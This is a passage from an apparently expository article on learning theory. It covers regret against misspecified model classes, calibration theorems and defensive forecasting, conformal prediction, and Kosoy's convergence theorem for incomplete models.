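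*Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) extends the analysis to forecasting one new observation from a batch of earlier ones. In one calculation, the hypotheses were coins with biases between 1/4 and 3/4, but the true bias could be anything. The worst-case regret for the thousandth flip was less than 0.2% higher than when the true bias was also restricted to that range.

### When the best expert is poor

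The alternating coin showed that a forecaster can have low regret and still forecast poorly. A forecaster can also do far better than its benchmark when the best expert is poor. Vituri and Feder illustrate this with sources in which each symbol depends on the one before, while every hypothesis is a coin with independent flips. Suppose a source changes its symbol so rarely that 1,000 flips are almost certain to be all heads or all tails, with equal probability. The fair coin has the lowest expected loss of any coin, 693. Laplace's rule loses only 6.9, so its regret against the fair coin is −686.

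The result depends on the benchmark. When all 1,000 flips are heads, the best coin in hindsight always lands heads and has no loss, so Laplace's rule has a regret of 6.9 against it.

### Long-range forecasts

Kosoy notes that guarantees for the unrealizable setting usually cover only short-term forecasts, because there is too little data to test long-term ones. Suppose a forecaster has 16 experts and ten years of daily data. For daily forecasts, the exponential-weights bound on regret against the best expert is about 0.02 per forecast. For non-overlapping forecasts a year ahead, there are only ten rounds, and the bound rises to 0.37 per forecast. That bound is almost useless, since always forecasting one half loses only 0.5 per forecast. A Bayesian forecaster with the true model in its class doesn't have this limit, because merging of opinions makes its forecasts of the entire future reliable.

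A model that predicts each next step well may still generate poor long sequences. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* for models that, like language models, produce a sequence one symbol (or *token*) at a time. They measured a model's error by the *squared Hellinger distance*, which is at most 2, between its distribution over whole sequences and the true one. If the class contains the truth, fitting by log loss gives an error that does not grow with the sequence length H. Otherwise, the fitted model's error can be larger than that of the best model in the class by a factor proportional to H or more.

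*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, described here with H = 10,000. One sequence in 10,000 begins with a visible cue, and all its bits are ones. In the other sequences, the bits are fair coin flips. The model has a single setting, θ, between 0 and 1. At θ = 0, it forecasts every bit as a fair coin flip, which is exactly right except after the cue. Raising θ to 1 increases the forecast probability of a one to 73% after the cue, but also to 50.25% without it.

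Minimizing log loss gives θ = 1, even with unlimited data. Averaged over all sequences, this lowers the loss by 0.38 nats on those with the cue and raises it by 0.125 nats on the rest. The model then produces about 25 too many ones in an ordinary sequence, or half a standard deviation, and its squared Hellinger error rises from 0.0002 to about 0.06. Log loss grows with the length of a badly predicted sequence, so a very rare kind of sequence can outweigh all the others.

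### The cost of computation

With unlimited computation, a learner can keep its squared Hellinger error within a constant factor of the best model's, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. But Rohatgi and colleagues show that doing this efficiently can be hard, even for a class that is easy to learn when it contains the truth. Their example is *autoregressive linear models*, which compute each next-symbol probability from a weighted sum of known features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, every efficient algorithm for this class sometimes has an error that exceeds the best model's by a factor that grows faster than any power of ln H.

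Jiang and colleagues found a sharper limit for binary sequences when the learner must return a single model from the class. An efficient algorithm can keep the factor to about √H, which is 100 for sequences of 10,000 bits. Unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better in every dimension.

The same difficulty affects expert advice, because exponential weights require a forecast from every expert. With N experts, the regret bound grows only with the square root of ln N, but the computation grows with N. For a class of Littlestone dimension 4 over 1,000 rounds, the agnostic construction uses about 42 billion experts, each running its own copy of Littlestone's algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak describe this as common in supervised learning, where many natural problems are easy in the realizable case but intractable in the agnostic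 one.

### When the learner changes the data

So far, the learner has seen how every expert would have done on each round. A learner that chooses actions may see only the result of the action it took. Its regret against the best of N separate actions can then grow with √N instead of √(ln N). With a million actions and 1,000 rounds, the regret bound is 83 if the learner sees every action's result, but a learner that sees only the results of its own actions cannot try most of them once.

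Actions can also change what happens later. Suppose a learner plays 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the learner's last move. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

A learner that always defects against Tit for Tat scores 1,004. No fixed action would have scored more against the moves Tit for Tat actually made, so the learner has zero regret against the best fixed action. A learner that always cooperates scores 3,000, but its regret is 2,000, because defecting on every round against the same cooperative moves would have scored 5,000. The exponential-weights bound still holds in this game, but a learner that minimizes this regret gets about a third of the points it could have had.

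A better benchmark would be the score each strategy would have earned if the learner had followed it from the start, including the opponent's reactions. But the learner sees only one history, and some mistakes are permanent. If one possible opponent never forgives defection and another never forgives cooperation, the first move may rule out the better outcome. Kosoy and Pathak report that in reinforcement learning, where actions affect later situations, agnostic guarantees are usually unattainable even with unlimited computation, because they would require far too much data.

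## What does calibration guarantee when no model is right?

A regret bound is only as useful as its benchmark, but *calibration* needs no benchmark because it compares a forecaster's probabilities with what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days when it forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability it uses.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

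Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that every Bayesian is certain of being calibrated in the long run. The theorem covers more than days with the same forecast. A tester may pick out days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as "days after rain". If the rule picks infinitely many days, the Bayesian is certain that the average forecast on those days and the share of them with rain will draw together. The proof is short:

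1. On each selected day, take the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, this error has an expected value of zero, whatever happened before.
2. Divide each error by the number of days selected so far, and add up the results. The running total is a martingale, and its variance never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, so it converges.
3. By a standard lemma about series, the average error then goes to zero.

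All the probabilities in this argument are the forecaster's own. If the true distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the forecaster's, as it is when the forecaster uses a mixture that contains the true distribution, then any event the forecaster gives probability one also has true probability one. Without absolute continuity, the theorem guarantees nothing about the actual data.

Laplace's rule can be calibrated even when its model is false. When heads and tails alternate, its forecasts and the frequency of heads both settle at one half. A tester who looks only at flips after a head will still catch the error, because the forecast there is about one half and heads never comes. When heads and tails come in blocks of doubling length, even ordinary calibration fails. Among flips with a forecast near one half, the share of heads keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.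 Laplace's rule gives probability zero to the set of sequences in which the frequency of heads never settles.

Dawid found the theorem troubling. Suppose a Bayesian announces a median for each day's maximum temperature, and the actual temperature is above it on 80 of the first 100 days. By the Bayesian's own probabilities, the days are like 100 independent fair coin flips, so the chance of 80 or more is about one in two billion. The Bayesian still can't raise the medians just because of this record, since the forecasts already take the whole past into account and a further correction would contradict them. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a machine, and replace them when they fail badly, even though this breaks the Bayesian rules.

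In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane was less worried. A complete prior already fixes the forecaster's response to every possible history, so Kadane asked why the forecaster should change anything after seeing one of them. He also thought that no person could write down such a prior.

### No deterministic forecaster is always calibrated

Dawid suggested that a Bayesian could escape the conflict only by being calibrated on every sequence, and doubted that this was possible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that it is not. For any prior, Oakes described a source that, given the prior's forecast x, produces rain with probability x + ½ if x is at most ½ and 1 − x if it is higher. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

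A simpler adversary, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, attribute to Dawid, makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half. To measure the damage, let n(p) be the number of days with forecast p and m(p) the number of those days with rain. The *calibration error* is the sum over all forecasts p of

|m(p) − p · n(p)|.

If p is below one half, it rains on all n(p) days, which contributes (1 − p) · n(p). If p is one half or more, it never rains, which contributes p · n(p). Each day therefore adds at least one half, so the total after T days is at least T/2.

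This covers every deterministic forecaster, Bayesian or not. The adversary's sequence is the same contrary sequence that guarantees a high log loss.

### Forecasting at random

The adversary needs to know which side of one half the forecast is on. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, prevent this by having the forecaster draw each forecast at random and requiring the adversary to fix the outcome before seeing the draw. The forecaster can then make the calibration error per day go to zero on every sequence.

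Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, outline a proof by Sergiu Hart. Here it is for a million days and 100 allowed forecasts, 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the true chance of rain each day, given the past. It could announce the nearest allowed forecast, which is off by at most 0.005. Over a million days, this adds at most 5,000 to the calibration error.
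2. Luck adds some more. On n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days differs from its expected value by at most √n/2 on average. The worst case is 10,000 days at each of the 100 forecasts, which adds 100 × 50 = 5,000.
3. In reality, the forecaster doesn't know these chances. But this is a finite game between two players with opposed goals, so the minimax theorem applies. A player who commits to the right random strategy can guarantee as much as one who learns the opponent's random strategy first. Some random forecaster therefore keeps its expected calibration error at 10,000 or less against every adversary, which is 0.01 per day.

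The minimax theorem only shows that this forecaster exists, and does not provide an efficient way to compute its forecasts.

### Defensive forecasting

The other way to avoid Dawid's counterexample is to keep the forecaster deterministic and weaken the tests. Dawid's adversary relies on treating a forecast just below one half differently from one just above it. An observer with finite precision could not tell the two apart, so it is reasonable to require only that the forecaster pass tests that change continuously with the forecast. Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, use a deterministic forecaster that satisfies a condition of this kind, called *weak* or *smooth calibration*.

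Vovk and colleagues reach the same goal by way of a gambler. Before each forecast, the gambler announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might make, and S must be continuous. If the outcome is y (1 for rain, 0 for none), the gambler receives

S(p) × (y − p).

A positive stake is a bet on rain at the forecaster's odds, and a negative stake is a bet against it. The forecaster sees the function S and chooses p as follows:

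- If S(p) = 0 for some p, forecast that p.
- If S is positive everywhere, forecast 1.
- If S is negative everywhere, forecast 0.

A continuous function that never equals zero keeps the same sign, so one of these cases always applies. In the first case, the gambler wins nothing. In the second, the payoff is S(1) × (y − 1), which is never positive, and the third is similar. The gambler's capital therefore never grows, whatever the weather.

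In one example round, the forecaster has already said 30% on ten days and 60% on ten others, and it rained on five days in each group. The 30% forecasts were too low by two rainy days in total, and the 60% forecasts were too high by one. The gambler bets that these errors will continue, staking 2 on rain if the new forecast is 30% or lower and −1 if it is 60% or higher. Between 30% and 60%, the stake falls in a straight line from 2 to −1.

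| Forecast | Stake | Gambler's payoff if it rains | Gambler's payoff if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The line crosses zero at 50%, so the forecaster announces 50%. It chose this number without a theory of the weather, by finding the forecast at which its own record gives the gambler no reason to bet either way.

Any statistical test that can be expressed as a continuous betting strategy can be used to construct a forecaster that passes it. By Ville's inequality, a gambler rarely gets rich betting against correct probabilities, and against this forecaster the gambler never does. To pass many tests at once, the forecaster plays against a single gambler who splits the starting capital among the tests' betting strategies. Against Dawid's adversary, the forecasts approach one half, sometimes just above it and sometimes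 just below, and it rains on about half of the days.

Vovk and colleagues tested one such forecaster on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts nearly matched those of Laplace's rule. When the zeros began, its forecasts fell fairly quickly, while Laplace's rule would still have given about 0.25 after all 1,000 zeros. During the ones, the forecasts rose again but paused around one half, probably because the forecaster had made many forecasts near that value during the random bits, and about half of those bits were ones.

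These methods forecast one binary outcome at a time. Kosoy extends the idea to a market that prices whole sequences. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that an idealized Bayesian predictor has a related calibration property on every sequence.

### How small can the error be?

For forecasters that randomize, Hart's argument gives a calibration error of order T^(2/3), the same rate that Foster and Vohra found. Nobody improved on it for more than two decades. In 2025, Dagan and colleagues reduced the exponent by an unspecified amount. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) then gave an efficient forecaster that beats T^(2/3). In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below two thirds, about 0.6629.

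There are also limits on what any forecaster can achieve. Fair coin flips alone force an error of order √T, since the number of heads varies by luck. In 2021, Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528, and Dagan and colleagues later raised it to T^0.54389. Leaving out constant factors, these exponents give the following errors over a million days:

| Result | Order of the error | Error after a million days |
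|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, 1998 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Upper bound, 2026 | T^0.6629 | 9,500 |
| Best lower bound | T^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Lower bound from coin flips | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

The newer forecasters do better by making errors that offset earlier ones. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 40%, and the forecaster knows that today's chance of rain is 35%. Announcing 40% is wrong, but it offsets some of the old excess. Dagan and colleagues modeled this as a game on a row of cells, each representing a narrow range of probabilities. A plus sign in a cell means it has rained too often at those forecasts, and a minus sign means it has rained too rarely. When the day's chance of rain falls in a cell, the forecaster's side may erase plus signs to the right of that cell and minus signs to the left, but then has to put a new sign in the cell. The fewer signs it can leave,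 the smaller the calibration error. Dai and Fishelson's improvement comes mostly from a better strategy for this game.

Smooth calibration error is the largest total of (outcome − forecast) × f(forecast), where f may be any function with values between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. Defensive forecasting keeps this error to order √T, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that no forecaster can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

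### Passing tests without knowing anything

A forecaster that announces 40% when it knows the chance is 35% gets a better calibration score for a worse forecast. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that calibration alone is therefore the wrong way to identify an expert. They recommend the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, which is the sum of two parts:

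- The *calibration score* is the average squared difference between each forecast and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast.
- The *refinement score* measures how mixed those groups of days are. It is zero if all days with the same forecast have the same weather.

Suppose that it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. Three forecasters then have the following scores:

| Forecast on odd / even days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier |
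|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated, but only the poorly calibrated one, which gives 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days, has learned the pattern. Its forecasts are also easy to repair. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the share of rainy days among the *earlier* days with the same forecast, which turns 75% and 25% into 100% and 0% from the third day on. They prove that on any sequence, this replacement lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the original calibration score. Dawid had worried that a Bayesian who departed from Bayesian rules to correct a bad record had no guarantee of doing better. Foster and Hart's result provides that guarantee, as measured by the Brier score.

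A forecaster that knows nothing can also pass tests more elaborate than calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that if a test does not reject true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass it on every sequence. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. Suppose a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes the test at least 95% of the time, whatever process generates the outcomes. If the ignorant forecaster knew how the adversary chooses outcomes, it could announce the true probabilities and pass just as often. By the minimax theorem, some random strategy does as well without this knowledge. Shmaya proved a similar result for every *Borel* test, a class that includes practically any test of the forecasts and outcomes that someone might write down.

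The gamblers of the earlier sections are still useful, because they bet against forecasters that followed their own models and did not take the test into account. A forecaster that is given the test in advance can choose its forecasts to pass it, and passing is then poor evidence that it has learned how the source behaves.

### What calibration does for decisions

Calibrated forecasts are still useful to people who act on them. Suppose carrying an umbrella incurs a loss of 0.3 and getting wet incurs a loss of 1, so it is best to carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. Someone who follows this rule with calibrated forecasts has almost no *swap regret*, which is their extra loss compared with the best rule of the form "whenever I took this action, I should have taken that one instead".

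To see why, take the n days with forecast p. If it rained on exactly pn of them, the action that is best for a probability of p was also the best single action for those days. If the number of rainy days was off by some amount, a different action could have saved at most twice that amount, provided all losses are between 0 and 1. Adding this up over all forecasts gives

swap regret ≤ 2 × calibration error.

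With a calibration error of 10,000 over a million days, no such replacement could have lowered the average daily loss by more than 0.02. The forecaster doesn't need to know anyone's losses, so this guarantee holds for everyone who acts on the same forecasts.

The protection is limited when the forecaster knows little. If it rains every other day and the forecast is always 50%, the user carries an umbrella every day and loses 0.3 per day, while someone who knew the pattern would lose 0.15. The user still has no swap regret, because the forecast is the same on dry days, when a different action would have been better, as on rainy days.

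Calibrated forecasts can also lead to poor results when opponents react to the player's moves. Against Tit for Tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response in each round to any forecast of the opponent's move. A player who best-responds to perfectly calibrated forecasts therefore always defects and has no swap regret, but scores far less than a player who always cooperates.

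Smooth calibration alone is not enough for a decision with a sharp threshold. Suppose getting wet is a loss of 1 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 0.3, so the user leaves the umbrella at home when the forecast is 30% or less. If an adversary makes it rain on exactly those days, smoothly calibrated forecasts will gather around 30%, and it will rain on about 30% of days. The user gets wet on every rainy day and carries an umbrella on every dry one, for an average loss of about 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Always carrying the umbrella or never carrying it would give an average loss of about 0.3.

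The forecaster can fix this by randomly rounding its smoothly calibrated forecast each day to one of the two nearest points on a grid, with probabilities that keep the average the same. With a grid of tenths, for example, 43% becomes 40% with probability 0.7 and 50% with probability 0.3. The adversary has to choose the weather before the rounding, so it can no longer target the threshold. If the grid has about T^(1/3) points, the rounding also gives an ordinary calibration guarantee at the classical rate, and the algorithm is easy to run.

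Foster and Vohra showed that if all players in a game respond optimally to calibrated forecasts of each other's play, the frequencies of play approach the set of *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, no player could gain by always replacing one of its actions with another. Kakade and Foster obtained a stronger result, that play approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria if all players respond to the same public, weakly calibrated forecast.

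For a single binary outcome, the forecaster can easily find the zero of a stake function by repeatedly halving the interval. But Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, proved that a fast general method with a low weak calibration error would yield a fast way to find approximate Nash equilibria. Computer scientists think it unlikely that such a fast way exists.

### Choosing better tests

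Defensive forecasting can pass any continuous tests someone chooses, so its value depends on which tests they choose. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with a very weak test, which requires the forecasts to add up to roughly the number of rainy days. A forecaster can pass it by giving rain probability 1 whenever the number of rainy days so far exceeds the sum of the forecasts, and probability 0 otherwise. This rule forecasts 0 on the first day and then repeats the previous day's outcome, so the two totals never differ by more than 1. But if rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, every forecast is completely certain and wrong.

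The remedy is to add tests. Each test is a weight that may depend on the day's circumstances and, continuously, on the forecast. The method works as follows:

1. For each test, keep a running total of (outcome − forecast) × weight.
2. On a new day, multiply each test's running total by the weight it would give to a forecast of p, and add up the results. This sum is the stake S(p) of a gambler who bets that all the past errors will continue.
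3. Forecast the p at which S(p) = 0, or an endpoint if there is no such p.

The running totals form a vector. Each day, its squared length changes by the squared length of the vector of that day's errors, plus twice the dot product of that vector with the previous totals. The forecaster chooses p so that this dot product, S(p) × (y − p), is never positive. If the squares of each day's weights sum to at most M², the squared length after T days is at most M²T, so no running total exceeds M√T.

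Now use two tests, one that counts only days after rain and one that counts only days after dry weather. Here M = 1, so after 10,000 days of alternating weather, each total is at most 100. There are about 5,000 days of each kind, so the average forecast is at most 2% after rain and at least 98% after dry weather. The forecaster has learned the pattern because the tests separate days by the previous day's weather.

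*Multicalibration* requires calibration within each of many groups of cases, which may overlap. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) motivates it by noting that ordinary calibration averages over the whole sequence, so it is weak when forecasts should depend on context. The guarantee for each group weakens as the number of groups grows. If every day belongs to all of 100 groups, M is 10 instead of 1, and the method needs 100 times as many days for the same bound on the average error over all days.

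Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced a more general goal in 2021, *outcome indistinguishability*. It is defined for a chosen set of functions of the day's circumstances, the forecast and the outcome. The forecasts meet the goal if the average value of each function is about what it would have been if every outcome had been drawn at random with the forecast probability. They can meet it even if the actual outcomes are nothing like random draws in ways these functions don't measure.

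Perdomo and Recht use this to derive a regret bound by applying it to the user's loss from acting on the forecasts and to the loss from each fixed action. If the outcomes really were random draws with the stated probabilities, acting on the forecasts would be at least as good as any fixed action. The total losses on the real outcomes are close to those expected from such draws, so acting on the forecasts must be nearly as good as any fixed action on the real outcomes too. If changing the outcome never changes the loss by more than 1, the regret against the best fixed action over T days is at most 2√(2T), or about 0.003 per day over a million days. This version requires the loss from acting on a forecast to vary continuously with the forecast, so it does not cover the umbrella threshold without some randomness.

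The benchmark can also be a class of rules that use the day's circumstances. *Omniprediction* aims to produce a single set of forecasts that many users with different loss functions can use to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class for their own loss. The forecaster does this by adding tests for every loss and every rule. A commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella and a farmer deciding when to harvest could then use the same published forecast.

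The method also recovers some guarantees for expert advice. Its regret against the best of N experts is again at most ln N for log loss and half that for squared error. These bounds hold even if the experts see the forecaster's probability and adjust their own in response.

Perdomo and Recht describe all this as bookkeeping that corrects past mistakes and involves no claim about the future. They argue that once someone has said how they will judge forecasts, and against what benchmark, simple accounting is often close to optimal. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, an algorithm with low regret against a class of rules can also be turned into a good predictor for new cases. But they stress that no algorithm can ensure that the benchmark itself is any good, which remains a judgment about the world.

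### Intervals that need no true model

*Conformal prediction* offers a similar kind of guarantee for intervals. In an earlier example, a forecaster assumed that observations had a variance of 1 when it was really 4, and its 95% intervals for the next observation contained it only about 67% of the time. Conformal prediction can correct the intervals without correcting the model:

1. Set aside 99 observations that played no part in fitting the model, and record how far each one was from its forecast.
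2. Find the 95th smallest of these 99 errors.
3. Make the interval for the next observation extend that far on either side of its forecast.

The guarantee requires the 99 observations and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it is one of the 95 smallest with probability 95% (or more, if there are ties). In the example, the interval would typically extend about 3.9 each way instead of 1.96. The argument holds for any model, but a bad model produces wider intervals.

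The 95% coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose that half of all days are calm, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and half are volatile, with a standard deviation of 3. An interval that extends about 4.9 either side of the forecast covers 95% of outcomes overall, but it contains nearly every outcome on calm days and only 90% on volatile ones. Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a time series, where the order of the observations often matters.

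Online versions of the method drop the assumption of exchangeability and aim for the right long-run coverage on every sequence. Perdomo and Recht show that this guarantee means little by itself, because a forecaster can meet it without looking at the data. Suppose a forecaster must announce an upper limit each day, and the limits must hold 90% of the time. It can announce the highest possible value on nine days out of ten and the lowest on the tenth. After T days, its coverage differs from 90% by less than 1/(T − 1).

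As with calibration, the solution is to test coverage separately in many situations, including different ranges of the announced limit. A forecaster that announced only the highest and lowest values would fail these tests, because the highest limit would always hold and the lowest never would. Perdomo and Recht give an efficient forecaster that passes them by choosing at random between two very close limits. The outcomes may come from a different distribution every day, even one that an adversary picks after seeing the forecaster's probabilities for the two limits. The only restriction is that the distribution must not put too much probability in a very narrow range, where the outcome could fall between the two limits.

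## What is an incomplete model, and how can a forecaster learn one?

Defensive forecasting can pass any list of continuous tests, but someone has to supply the list. Partial knowledge is one source of tests. A person may be confident about one feature of a process and have no idea about the rest. An incomplete model is a hypothesis about that feature alone, and a forecaster can learn it from data.

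### Sets instead of single measures

An incomplete model is a convex set of probability measures over whole sequences. The set contains every measure that has the chosen features, however much the measures differ in other ways. Kosoy gives three examples:

- The observations are bits, numbered from 0, and every odd-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The even-numbered bits can be anything.
- The observations are numbers from 0 to 3, and the next one is odd. The model leaves open how the probability divides between 1 and 3.
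- The observations take three possible values, and each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. This describes any process seen through a sensor that reports a random value 30% of the time, since the noise alone gives each value a probability of 0.1.

A source *satisfies* an incomplete model if its measure is in the set. A complete model is a set with one member. A source can satisfy only one complete model but many incomplete ones. For example, a source might repeat every odd-numbered bit and also produce ones at least 60% of the time.

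A set of measures is *convex* if every mixture of two measures in the set is also in the set. The examples are all convex. For instance, if a coin toss chooses between two sources that both repeat their odd-numbered bits, the combined source repeats them too.

Philosophers and statisticians also use such sets, called credal sets, to represent a person's beliefs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces them to Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, and describes them as a simple way to represent Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty without probabilities). Kosoy's forecaster instead treats each set as one hypothesis among many, and still outputs a single ordinary probability measure.

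### Why not average over the set?

A Bayesian might replace the set with an average of its members. For the repetition rule, this could mean treating the even-numbered bits as fair coin flips. But the average is a complete model, and it implies something the set did not: that about half of the even-numbered bits will be ones and that they will follow no pattern. If this is wrong, the model can lose its weight even if the repetition rule holds.

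Suppose each odd-numbered bit does repeat the even-numbered bit before it, and the even-numbered bits are independent and are ones 90% of the time. A mixture forecaster gives equal prior weight to the averaged model and to an independent model, which treats all bits as independent with a 90% chance of a one. The averaged model has an expected log loss of 0.693 on each pair of bits, all of it on the even-numbered bit. The independent model has an expected loss of 0.325 on each bit, or 0.650 per pair. After 500 pairs, the odds typically favor the independent model by about two billion to one. If the next even-numbered bit is a zero, the forecaster then gives a 90% chance that a one will follow, although another zero is certain.

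Adding a third model with both features would fix this case, but the even-numbered bits could follow some other pattern, and a short list of complete models cannot cover every pattern. The incomplete model avoids this problem because its members together give the next even-numbered bit every possible probability of being a one, so no even-numbered bit can count as evidence against the model.

Sleeping experts come closer, but they can learn the repetition rule only for forecasts of the next bit. They also have to give a full distribution whenever they are awake, so they cannot express Kosoy's other two examples.

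### Updating an incomplete model

When the number of possible observations is finite, updating an incomplete model is simple. The forecaster takes every measure in the set that gave the observed history a positive probability, conditions it on that history by Bayes' rule, and adds any limits of the resulting measures. Kosoy proves that the updated set is again convex. In the repetition model, if the latest bit is a one in an even-numbered position, the updated set contains every measure under which the next bit is a one and all later pairs match. If an earlier pair did not match, the updated set is empty.

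The members of the set have no weights, so the data cannot shift weight among them. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a coin's chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. The set must be convex, so it also includes all mixtures of these two measures. If 75 of the next 100 flips are heads, the data favor the 3/4 coin by a factor of 3⁵⁰, but the updated set still contains the 1/4 coin and every mixture of the two. This is because the set includes all possible prior weights, and for any posterior weights, some prior weights would have led to them.

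A forecaster can learn which incomplete models hold, but it does not learn which member of a set is true. A forecaster that needs to identify the coin should therefore list the two coins as separate hypotheses.

Conditioning is harder when observations are real numbers, because any exact history may have probability zero. Kosoy therefore allows some freedom in choosing the updated sets. Each set must be convex and must contain the correctly conditioned version of each original measure (with probability one). Also, if a sequence of histories and permitted measures converges, the limiting measure must be permitted for the limiting history. Kosoy calls such a choice a *regular upper bound*, because the sets may be larger than necessary. Larger sets weaken the guarantee. For example, the set of all measures always qualifies, but the guarantee is then trivial because every forecast is already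 in the set.

### The convergence theorem

Let H be a countable list of incomplete models. After the first n observations of a sequence x, write Fₙ(x) for the forecast, which is a measure over whole sequences that agree with x so far. Write Mₙ(x) for the updated version of a model M. Kosoy proves that a single forecaster F exists such that, for every M in H and every measure μ in M,

dₙ(Fₙ(x), Mₙ(x)) → 0 with μ-probability one.

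Here dₙ is the distance from the forecast to the nearest member of the updated set. In words, the forecasts converge to every model on the list that the source satisfies. The forecaster does not need to know in advance which models those are.

The same forecaster works for every μ in the set, so the source can be an adversary that reads the forecasts. Suppose the adversary always chooses the bit that the forecaster considers less likely, as in the earlier contrary sequence, but writes each bit twice. The forecaster never predicts the even-numbered bits well, but its probability for the correct odd-numbered bit approaches one because the source satisfies the repetition model.

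The adversary has to run the forecaster to produce this sequence, so the source is at least as complex as the forecaster. According to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which funded the work, the main advantage over classical Bayesian inference is that the forecaster can make useful predictions about an environment too complex for it to model fully.

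A countable list of models is less limiting when the models can be incomplete. Suppose a coin has a bias of 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A list of all coins with rational biases does not contain it. But the coin satisfies the incomplete model "each flip has between a 70% and a 71% chance of heads", and also the one with limits of 70.7% and 70.8%. Only countably many intervals have rational endpoints, so a list can include them all. The forecast converges to every interval that contains the true bias, so its probability of heads on the next flip converges to the bias.

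### Measuring the distance

The theorem uses the *Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance*. To compare two measures, take a function f that assigns a number to each sequence, and compare its expected values under the two measures. The distance is the largest possible difference,

d(μ, ν) = sup { E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] },

over all functions whose largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1. Up to a constant factor, this is the *earth mover's distance*, the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, where moving probability further takes more effort.

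The slope of f depends on how we measure the distance between two sequences. The theorem would be trivial under one natural measure, 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the first position at which the sequences differ. After 20 observations, all the sequences still possible agree in their first 20 positions, so they are within about a millionth of each other. Any two forecasts would then also be that close, even if one gave the next bit a 1% chance of being a one and the other gave it 99%.

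Kosoy therefore rescales the distance after every observation. In the repetition example, the distance between two sequences after n observations is 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of observations before they first differ. Sequences that differ at the next observation are 1 apart, and sequences that first differ ten observations later are 1/1,024 apart.

We can work out what this means for probabilities. If two forecasts are within ε of each other, their probabilities for an event that depends only on the next k observations differ by at most

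(2ᵏ⁻¹ + ½) ε.

With ε = 0.0001, the two forecasts differ by at most 0.00015 for the next bit, but they can differ by about 0.1 for an event that depends on the next 11 bits. As ε goes to zero, the difference vanishes for any fixed k. The forecaster therefore becomes nearly certain that the next pair will match, and likewise for the tenth pair from now or the pair at any other fixed distance ahead.

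The rescaling can also give more weight to the future as time passes. For example, after n observations we could treat any difference in the next n observations as a full distance of 1, and the forecasts would become accurate over a growing period. *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets*, which gives an earlier version of the theorem, notes that the conclusion is stronger when the weights fall off more slowly, but always weaker than convergence in total variation.

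Merging of opinions uses total variation distance, which covers events that depend on the entire future. Suppose a forecast gives each future pair an independent 99.9% chance of matching. This is nearly right for the next pair, but it gives probability zero to the event that all future pairs match, which has probability one under every measure in the repetition model. The total variation distance from the model is therefore 1, the largest possible value. Kosoy's theorem allows forecasts like this at every stage, provided the 99.9% rises toward 100% as data accumulate. *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets* leaves open whether a version of the theorem holds for total variation.

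Even the weaker result helps with long-range forecasts, where ordinary regret bounds are weak. If a simple rule holds every day, the forecaster can test it daily and then apply it to distant days. *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, which outlined the idea informally, gives long-term planning as a main reason for learning incomplete models.

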